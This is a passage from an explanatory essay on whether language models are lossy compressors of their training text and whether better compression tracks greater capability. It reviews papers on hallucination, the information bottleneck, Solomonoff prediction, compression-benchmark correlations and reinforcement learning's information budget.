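Chiang's test for when the analogy would stop applying is whether models can write text good enough to train their successors. This tests the quality of the output more than the amount of information in the weights. A model could write excellent arithmetic exercises for its successor and still get the opening dates of museums wrong.

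### Removing randomness and adding it back

A week after the essay appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied with *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) on the blog Computational Complexity. A JPEG program is meant to recreate one particular picture. ChatGPT doesn't need to recreate a particular Wikipedia article, because many other articles would explain the subject as well or better. Fortnow treats the real article as a random choice from a set of possible ones. In his account, training removes the randomness, much as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and the model adds new randomness when it writes.

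Formally, the model is a short program p that describes a set of m possible articles, and the length of p plus log₂ m is about the Kolmogorov complexity of the real article. This is a two-part code in which p describes the structure and the choice of one article from the set supplies the unpredictable detail. If the set has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, picking out the original takes 1,000 bits. A chatbot can skip those bits and pick a member at random.

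Fortnow's account explains paraphrase better than Chiang's does. If the set contains only good articles, another article drawn from it isn't a damaged copy of the first. But a museum opened in only one year, so a set that allows several opening years contains mostly false articles. New randomness can safely change the wording but not the year. Fortnow concedes that real models fall short of the ideal and will sometimes make mistakes.

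A reader of the blog defended Chiang by defining the original as the knowledge and grammar in the training text, rather than its exact bytes. On that definition, ChatGPT does recreate the original, with losses. Rinberg and colleagues side more with Fortnow. They argue that a lossy image has a definite original to compare it with, but a chatbot's answer usually doesn't, because the user wants a good response rather than one specific sequence of words.

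### Why the errors look like facts

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) offer a reason why limited memory makes a model produce confident errors rather than forget and answer "I don't know". In their setting, a model must judge whether a statement belongs to a list of arbitrary facts, and true statements are a tiny share of all plausible ones.

Suppose a program keeps only a short fingerprint of each fact. It will recognize every fact on the list, but it will also accept any false statement whose fingerprint happens to match, and it can't tell the two apart. Guo and Li proved that the best possible use of limited memory has this form when the penalty is logarithmic, as in language model training. The model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most false statements zero, and gives a fraction q of the false statements exactly the confidence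 it gives to facts. The memory needed per fact is

log₂(1/q) bits

so with ten bits per fact, about one false statement in a thousand looks true. That would still be a great many. Of all 13-digit numbers, nearly ten billion would pass as members of a list of 10,000. An exact list would take about 31 bits per number.

No confidence threshold can remove these errors, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts the matching falsehoods. Without more memory, a model that declines to answer more often can make fewer false claims only by also rejecting true ones.

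Guo and Li trained small networks with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters to learn a list of 15,145 random strings. Some strings not on the list scored as high as those on it. In the model with one parameter per string, the information behind the scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. Guo and Li also trained adapters for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on real ISBNs (book identifiers) and on random numbers of the same length. Both results were 14–22% above the minimum, so the model's previous training gave it no visible advantage in storing arbitrary numbers.

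The theorem supports Chiang's comparison for arbitrary facts, because the best compressed memory produces sharp errors, as the photocopier did. But the theorem covers judging statements, not writing them. Wang and colleagues also list other causes of factual errors, including outdated knowledge, conflicting evidence and pressure to follow instructions.

### The information bottleneck

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, tried to measure lossy compression inside language models. They used the information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory in which the only information worth keeping is whatever helps to predict a target. For an input X, an internal representation Z and a target Y, the ideal representation minimizes

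I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other, and β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. The researchers call the first term complexity and the second expressivity.

A model's internal states, or activations, are long lists of numbers, so calculating their entropy directly isn't practical. Conklin and colleagues estimated it as follows:

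1. Run the model on 10,000 samples of web text and scale every internal state to length one, which makes it a point on a sphere.
2. Scatter 100 random reference points over the sphere and divide each state among them, with larger shares for nearer points.
3. Average the shares over all tokens, calculate the entropy of the result, and average over the layers.
4. Repeat the calculation for one input token at a time. The average drop in entropy is the information that the states carry about the token.

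The estimates for OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, showed two phases. In the first, the model's information about the following text rose. In the second, as its loss levelled off, the model lost information about the input but kept most of its information about the following text. The 32-billion-parameter version went through the same two phases, while the 1-billion version went through only the first.

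The researchers then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. The ratio of expressivity to complexity, their measure of good compression, had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance. The correlation was 0.76 for preference information, which measures how much a model's internal states reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. The stronger correlation is therefore with which information a model keeps, not how strongly it compresses. The preference data often favored correct answers, so models that distinguish good answers from bad ones would probably score well anyway.

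These measurements show how much of a passage remains in a model's activations while it reads, not how much training text its weights hold. A model could discard most of its input however large its weights were. The passages were also short, at most 512 tokens, and each estimate used at most four tokens of context. The "optimal" bound is a simplified line on which complexity equals expressivity. The true limit can be stricter, so distance from the line isn't exactly distance from the best possible compression.

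Earlier claims of this kind were controversial. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted the two phases in 2015, and they appeared in a 2017 experiment on small networks that classified handwritten digits. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge two later objections. Saxe and colleagues found that the second phase could depend on the type of mathematical function in the network, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't necessarily need compression to generalize. The OLMo results extend the pattern to large language models. But Goldfeld's objection still stands, because correlations between finished models can't show that compression causes generalization.

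### Wording, meaning or acceptance

How much information an approximate copy needs depends on which differences count as errors. In a 1949 exposition of information theory published with Shannon, Warren Weaver distinguished three problems of communication: transmitting symbols accurately, conveying the intended meaning, and having the desired effect on the recipient (recounted in Bai, *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, 2025). For a language model, these correspond roughly to reproducing the exact wording, reproducing the content, and giving an answer that the user accepts.

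If four sentences are equally likely, identifying one takes two bits. If they form two pairs, and the sentences within each pair mean the same thing, conveying the meaning takes only one bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) proves that the rate for meaning is never higher than the rate for symbols. *Semantic Rate-Distortion Theory with Applications* (2025) sets separate limits on errors in meaning and errors in symbols, which would suit a text that needs the right meaning and nearly the right words.

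Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measured the saving on 64 very short children's stories. Their encoder wrote a summary of each story, and a language model made up to eight attempts to expand it into a full story, each with a different random seed. Another model judged whether an attempt matched the original's characters, conflict, main events and ending. The compressed file contained the summary and the number of a seed that gave an acceptable story.

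| What the reader gets back | Average bits per story |
|---|---|
| Exact text, using gzip | 2,820 |
| Exact text, using a language model's predictions | 445.5 |
| Same plot, trying one summary | 292.1 |
| Same plot, best of 64 summaries | 127.5 |

The space needed rose with each requirement the researchers added, from the characters alone to the whole plot, but giving up the exact wording reduced it only by a factor of 3.5. If all of Llama 3 8B's training text shrank that much further, the model would have room for about one part in 540 instead of one in 1,900. The stories had little detail to lose, and an AI judge decided which versions were acceptable, so the factor could be quite different for other texts. A one-page plot summary of a long novel would save far more space by leaving out far more detail.

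Rinberg and colleagues found a similar saving on chatbot answers. Asking a model to rewrite its answer more concisely before compression roughly halved the size of the compressed file. They got much smaller files by requiring only a correct solution. In this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions and revised its answer. Only the ten replies counted as the compressed message. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku then solved 7% to 72%, depending on the test.

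Those ten bits had less effect than the headline suggests, because Haiku did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, and slightly better on two of the eight. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to send the answer itself. The average Opus solution to these problems was 1,083 tokens long, but a reader who wants only the final number can do without nearly all of that information.

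Training can also change which errors matter. Conklin argues that predicting text makes one set of distinctions important, and that later training on human preferences replaces it with one based on what people find helpful. This later training rewards a model less for preserving the original wording and more for producing something acceptable.

Reconstructed text can be acceptable and still lose facts. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted words from BBC news reports and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash restore them. They scored each reconstruction on its similarity in meaning to the original (measured with another language model's word representations), its overlap in wording, and the share of named entities, such as people and places, that survived.

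| Share of the text kept | Meaning | Wording | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.923 | 93.7% |
| 50% | 0.931 | 0.664 | 72.2% |
| 10% | 0.853 | 0.191 | 26.8% |

At half length, the meaning score was still 0.93, although more than a quarter of the names were gone. In one report, "general election" came back as "general Kennedy". A different way of choosing the deletions raised the meaning score to 0.948 but preserved only 65.3% of the names. A method can therefore score higher on meaning while losing more facts. The meaning score is also lenient. It was 0.853 even when nearly three-quarters of the names were gone.

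### Answers that allow no error

If models seem to know so much because users tolerate errors, they should do worse where users can't tolerate any. They do worse on dates, where a wrong year is no use to the reader however well the rest of the answer reads. In Bojie Li's test, models on average missed the founding or opening year more than half the time, even for the best-known group of subjects, although the largest models would do better.

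Exact quotation is harder still. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for fewer than 1% of the Wikipedia passages tested from its training data. A famous line is easier to quote because it may occur in thousands of documents, but the result is a fair indication for ordinary prose.

A citation combines several details. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of five parts right (say the author, title, journal, year and page), and the errors were independent, the whole citation would be correct only 59% of the time. One wrong digit makes an ISBN invalid, and the reader can't tell from the number which digit to change.

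Mathematics problems also allow no error in the final answer, yet even a small model like Haiku 4.5 solves most of the problems in the two standard tests. So users' tolerance for error explains some of what models appear to remember, but not their ability to calculate.

A system can store details separately when they need to be exact. *SemanticZip* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026), a pilot study with five test cases, proposes keeping exact and safety-critical details in a protected part of the compressed text and having a language model reconstruct only the predictable remainder. A chatbot that looks up a date or quotation does much the same, because it takes the detail from a source and uses its weights only to write the sentence around it.

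## Whether better compression means greater capability

Models can solve mathematics problems they have never seen, which neither exact nor approximate recall explains. Supporters of the compression argument say models acquired this ability by learning to compress text. Writing a text in fewer bits requires finding regularities in it, and many of those regularities also hold in new problems.

The Hutter Prize's question page gives a Wikipedia passage about markup languages with twelve words missing. A program that only matches patterns could fill in "HTML" and "XML", because both appear earlier in the passage. Filling in "represented" requires some grammar, "two" the idea of counting, and "SGML" knowledge of the subject. The more of this a predictor has learned, the fewer bits it needs to encode the missing words. Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) makes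 a similar point about conversation, that answering "What are roses?" seems to require the same knowledge as predicting what comes after "Roses are".

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this intuition into a general method of prediction. His predictor considers every possible computer program and trusts short ones more. It gives a text x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

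where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. As more of the text arrives, programs that predicted something else drop out of the sum.

If a program of L bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−L) however long it gets, so the code for it never exceeds L bits. If the predictor always guesses the likelier next bit, each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the code, because the right bit had a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor can therefore make at most L mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program.

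A similar result covers sources that involve chance. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the expected sum of squared differences between Solomonoff's probabilities and the true ones can't exceed a limit set by the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution. The source only has to be computable, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter concludes that this solves the problem of an unknown environment for every prediction or classification task. He then adds decision theory to choose the action with the best expected result.

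No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. The choice of programming language also changes the weight the predictor gives each program. This makes no difference in the long run, but it can matter for any text of limited length.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer small predictors. It requires the source of the data to have a short description, but the predictor itself keeps track of every program that still fits the data so far.

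### Sutskever's two files

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied these ideas to neural networks in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, where he tried to explain why training a model to predict unlabelled data should help with a different task. The Decoder reported on the talk in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a transcript of his argument.

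Let X be a large file of ordinary text and Y a file of examples of a task. Suppose a compressor reduces X to 100 megabytes and Y to 10, but reduces the two joined files to 104. The six megabytes saved by joining them come from structure the files share. A better compressor finds more of this structure, so it can use X to compress Y further.

Sutskever calls a method low-regret if no other method could have got much more help from X. The ideal method is a compressor that finds the shortest program that outputs a given file. Its result is never longer than another compressor's by more than the length of that compressor's decompressor, because the decompressor and its compressed file together form a program that outputs the original. Low regret doesn't guarantee that X is useful, since even the ideal compressor learns nothing about the task if X is random noise.

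| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Predicting a text better means coding it in fewer bits | Proved |
| An ideal predictor learns any computable source | Proved, but no computer can run it |
| Compressing X and Y together captures all the help that X can give with Y | Proved for the ideal compressor, up to small terms; Sutskever omits the proof |
| Training a neural network approximates a search for the shortest program | Assumed |
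| Internet text shares a lot of structure with the tasks people care about | Assumed, with much practical support |
| A model that predicts well will also act well | True of an ideal decision-maker, assumed for real models |

Sutskever supports the assumption about training with an analogy in which a network is a kind of computer and adjusting its parameters is a search over the programs it can run. He says the theory still needs "lots of waving of hands", and that people can explain GPT models without it, since a model that has learned what text tends to follow other text will continue a pattern. He therefore looked for evidence in images. In 2020 OpenAI trained models to predict the next pixel, and the models that predicted better developed internal representations that were more useful for classifying pictures. The models came close to the best methods of the time on ImageNet but didn't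 match them.

In this theory, larger networks are better because they come closer to the ideal compressor. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that a model is capable because its weights are small.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the link between compression and capability on 31 public models. They used recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, with roughly 100 million characters of each. For each type of text, they compared the models' code length per character with their scores on benchmarks of the corresponding ability (knowledge, programming or mathematics). They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context so that none had an advantage from a longer context window.

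The average score rose almost in a straight line as code length fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect fit, and scores were typically 3.1 percentage points from the line. Within each of the three fields, the correlation was about −0.95. Models with unusual designs fitted the same line. Huang and colleagues called the relationship a universal principle, which is a strong conclusion from this sample. Twelve of the models specialized in code or mathematics and took only the tests in their own field, so the overall correlation is based on at most 19 models.

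Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They also gave unusually high probabilities to the benchmark questions, which suggests they may have trained on them, and the researchers left these models out of the correlation for mathematics. The link between compression and scores was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, for example when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages.

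### New text and exam questions

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison using the 80 base models and the July 2026 text from their benchmark. They tested every model on MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions, without worked examples, and compared the ranking by accuracy with the ranking by compression rate.

| Text used to measure compression | Rank correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers and code together | −0.884 |
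| Each of the nine technical categories separately | −0.853 to −0.883 |
| All 14 categories, including news and fiction | −0.871 |

The 95% confidence interval for the top row runs from −0.942 to −0.783, so the small differences between rows mean little.

The models ranged from 135 million to 36 billion parameters, and larger models usually do better at both prediction and exams. The two would therefore correlate strongly even if compression reflected only a model's size and the quality of its training. Tan and colleagues don't report the correlation among models of equal size.

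They did adjust for size when they compared types of text. Models that compressed scientific papers unusually well for their size tended to do the same with code (a correlation of 0.838), and news and fiction were similarly related (0.812). The correlation between code and news was practically zero, so a single ranking by compression combines at least two abilities. For example, Llama 2 13B, from 2023, compressed news better than the newer Qwen3-8B did (to 7.99% of its original size, against 8.61%) but compressed mathematics papers less well (7.07% against 6.15%).

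Out-of-date knowledge can also make a model compress text less well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested models on text from each month between 2017 and 2023. The first LLaMA models and Llama 2 compressed BBC news about equally well up to early 2020, when the older models' training data ended. After that, the older models' compression deteriorated quickly, while Llama 2's held steady until its own data ended in September 2022. The older models could still reason about the news as well as before, but they didn't know the new names and events.

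### Compression per unit of computing

Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, propose a measure that sets compression against the cost of running a model:

information capacity = (text bits per token − code length per token + b) / log₂(operations per token)

The metric doesn't measure how much a model can store, despite its name. On the paper's mixed text collection, a Qwen3-8B token covers an average of 33.80 bits of raw text and takes 2.87 bits to encode, a saving of 30.93 bits. The model performs about 15.4 billion operations per token, and the base-2 logarithm of that count is about 33.85. Adding b = −24 to the saving and dividing by the logarithm gives 6.93 / 33.85, or 0.205.

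The offset b makes models of different sizes in a family score nearly the same. Without it, smaller models would score higher. This consistency is therefore partly a result of how the researchers defined the measure. It is still useful for forecasting, because they could estimate a large model's code length from one small model in the same family, usually within a few percent.

Across model families, the measure mostly reflects how much text fits into a token (the correlation was above 0.98). GLM-4-9B scored 0.229 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.178, but their compression rates, calculated as code length divided by text size, were nearly the same at 8.7% and 8.6%. GLM's longer tokens mean it needs less compute to process the same text, but they don't make its predictions better.

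July 2026 data from Tan and colleagues complicate the evidence that Yuan and colleagues give for a link between compression and programming ability. Gemma 3 had a far lower information capacity on code than Qwen3, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 25.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 57.5 for Qwen3-8B. But in Tan and colleagues' data, the base versions of these two models compressed Python almost equally well, to 4.82% and 4.74%. Something other than compression must account for most of the gap in programming scores. A likely candidate is post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

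### Better predictions or smaller weights

The correlations support the claim that models which predict text better tend to be more capable, but not the claim that models are more capable when their weights are smaller relative to their training data. People often confuse the two claims because both sound like "better compression".

Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model, 210 for the 70-billion model and 37 for the 405-billion model. The largest model is the most capable even though it had the fewest training tokens per parameter, so compressing more text into each parameter does not by itself make a model more capable.

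Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, trained on about 18 trillion tokens, shows the same result over a wider range. The compression rates are averages over the 14 categories of July 2026 text.

| Qwen2.5 model | Tokens per parameter | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 36,000 | 9.21% |
| 1.5 billion | 12,000 | 8.00% |
| 3 billion | 5,800 | 7.55% |
| 7 billion | 2,400 | 7.05% |
| 14 billion | 1,200 | 6.62% |
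| 32 billion | 550 | 6.45% |

The model with the smallest weights relative to its data predicts new text worst.

A developer can also raise the number of tokens per parameter by adding text. This improves prediction, whereas using fewer parameters worsens it, so the ratio itself explains neither result. Yuan and colleagues measured TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, at six points in its training. Between 0.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the ratio rose from about 450 to 2,700 tokens per parameter, and the code length fell from 3.29 to 2.74 bits per token.

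The evidence does support a weaker version of the claim, that limited capacity may force a model to learn shared patterns. Morris and colleagues found that small models began to generalize better once the data exceeded their storage capacity. At 3.7 bits per token of text and 3.6 bits per parameter, a model reaches that point at roughly one token per parameter. Storing all of Llama 3's training text would take about 15 trillion parameters, so even the 405-billion-parameter model is far past the threshold. But none of these results suggests that a much tighter limit works better.

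Estimates of how much of its training text a model could store depend on how many bits a parameter can hold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. Counting about 30 bits per parameter, it calculates a capacity of three bits per token, nearly enough to store the text. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity is 0.36 bits per token, a tenth of what the text contains.

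The size of the weights is also a poor guide to how compactly a model represents what it has learned. Qiu and colleagues compared models with equal loss and found that the larger ones had shorter descriptions.

### Better assistants that predict text worse

After post-training, how well a model predicts text is no longer a good guide to how useful it is. Yuan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it made them worse at predicting plain text. The decline was larger in recent models, whose developers use more elaborate methods, including several stages of reinforcement learning.

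Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, had an information capacity of 0.176 as a base model and 0.160 as an assistant. Under the information capacity formula, this drop corresponds to a rise in code length from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token. The assistant's compression rate was therefore 9.7%, about the same as that of a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. This similarity is not good evidence that the assistant is only as capable as a model about one-twentieth its size.

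A model whose code length rises after post-training may have lost little knowledge. Code length depends on the probability a model gives each token, not just on how it ranks the tokens. Yuan and colleagues showed this by changing the temperature setting of the base version of Qwen3-8B to make likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones less likely. The weights and the tokens' ranking stayed the same, but the code length rose by 10%, from 2.87 to 3.17 bits. If post-training makes a model similarly overconfident on ordinary text, part of the increase in code length comes from a change in calibration.

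Huang and colleagues had left out models with this further training because they learn to predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text. They also cited the then common belief that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and stays roughly fixed afterwards. Reasoning models have since made that belief hard to defend.

### How few bits reinforcement learning supplies

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model may write thousands of tokens for each right-or-wrong result, which provides at most one bit of information. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the result provides 0.08 bits on average.

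Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information training runs supply. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The model's weights can hold about 29 billion bits, 90,000 times as much. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained in this way.

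If these estimates are right, a very small set of added weights should be able to hold everything the run teaches. In a test of this prediction, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, which has about 3 million parameters for this model, reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder problems, training progressed almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full training. With both methods, the model learned to check its own work and to backtrack after a mistake.

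In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, every token of the example text supplies information, and small adapters kept learning, but more slowly, once the dataset exceeded their capacity. This difference supports the idea that reinforcement learning needs little storage, although one bit per attempt is an upper limit, not a measurement of what the weights absorbed.

A few bits can have a large effect if the model already has the abilities it needs. Twenty bits are enough to select one option out of a million. On that view, pretraining supplies many ways to approach a problem, good and bad, and reinforcement learning teaches the model which ones to use.

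*Beyond Compression* (2026) tests how far this explanation goes. Its title uses "compression" in a different sense, to mean that a model needs fewer attempts to find an answer it could already find with many. On easy problems, post-training in mathematics mainly had this effect. On hard problems, it also let models solve some that the base model couldn't. But training on solutions written by another model was enough to produce this gain, and such solutions supply information with every token. The result therefore shows that post-training can add ability, but not that a few bits of reward can do so alone.

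### Replies from those who equate the two

Defenders can answer that these tests use the wrong text. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, compression of a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers tracked success at solving problems with short programs better than compression of either alone. By the same logic, a fair test of a reasoning model would measure its code length on correct worked solutions, which may well be shorter than its base model's. But this reply weakens the original claim, because applying the claim then requires knowing in advance which text represents the ability. A model that gives high probability to good solutions is also, by definition, already close to one that writes them.

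Hutter's theory treats prediction and decision-making as separate parts of intelligence, so reinforcement learning could improve how a model uses its predictions while the predictions still come from compressing text. Yuan and colleagues similarly regard the loss at the end of pretraining as a reliable indicator of how well the finished assistant will perform, but the gap between Gemma and Qwen in programming suggests that it can be only a rough indicator.

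The change that reinforcement learning makes to a model can be compact. Bridgewater (2026) trains a large model with reinforcement learning, then transfers what it learned to a small set of added parameters. If those parameters fit into a few kilobytes, their short description makes it possible to guarantee that the skill carries over to new problems. This supports the link between short descriptions and generalization, but not the use of raw-text compression as a measure of skill, because those few kilobytes may improve the skill without improving the prediction of ordinary text.

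Even the Hutter Prize is less strict about the size of the weights than its scoring suggests. Its question page recommends that entrants with huge networks train them during decompression, as *tufazip* does, so the trained weights don't count. A network that merely memorizes gains nothing from training this way, because the score depends on how well it predicts text it hasn't yet read.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes leaving model size out of the score. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size, so a contest on one gigabyte excludes the models that now matter. The essay would instead test models on Wikipedia edits made after the models are submitted, so the answers could not be copied into the weights, and would set a fixed limit on computing. Every entrant would also receive the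 current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them.
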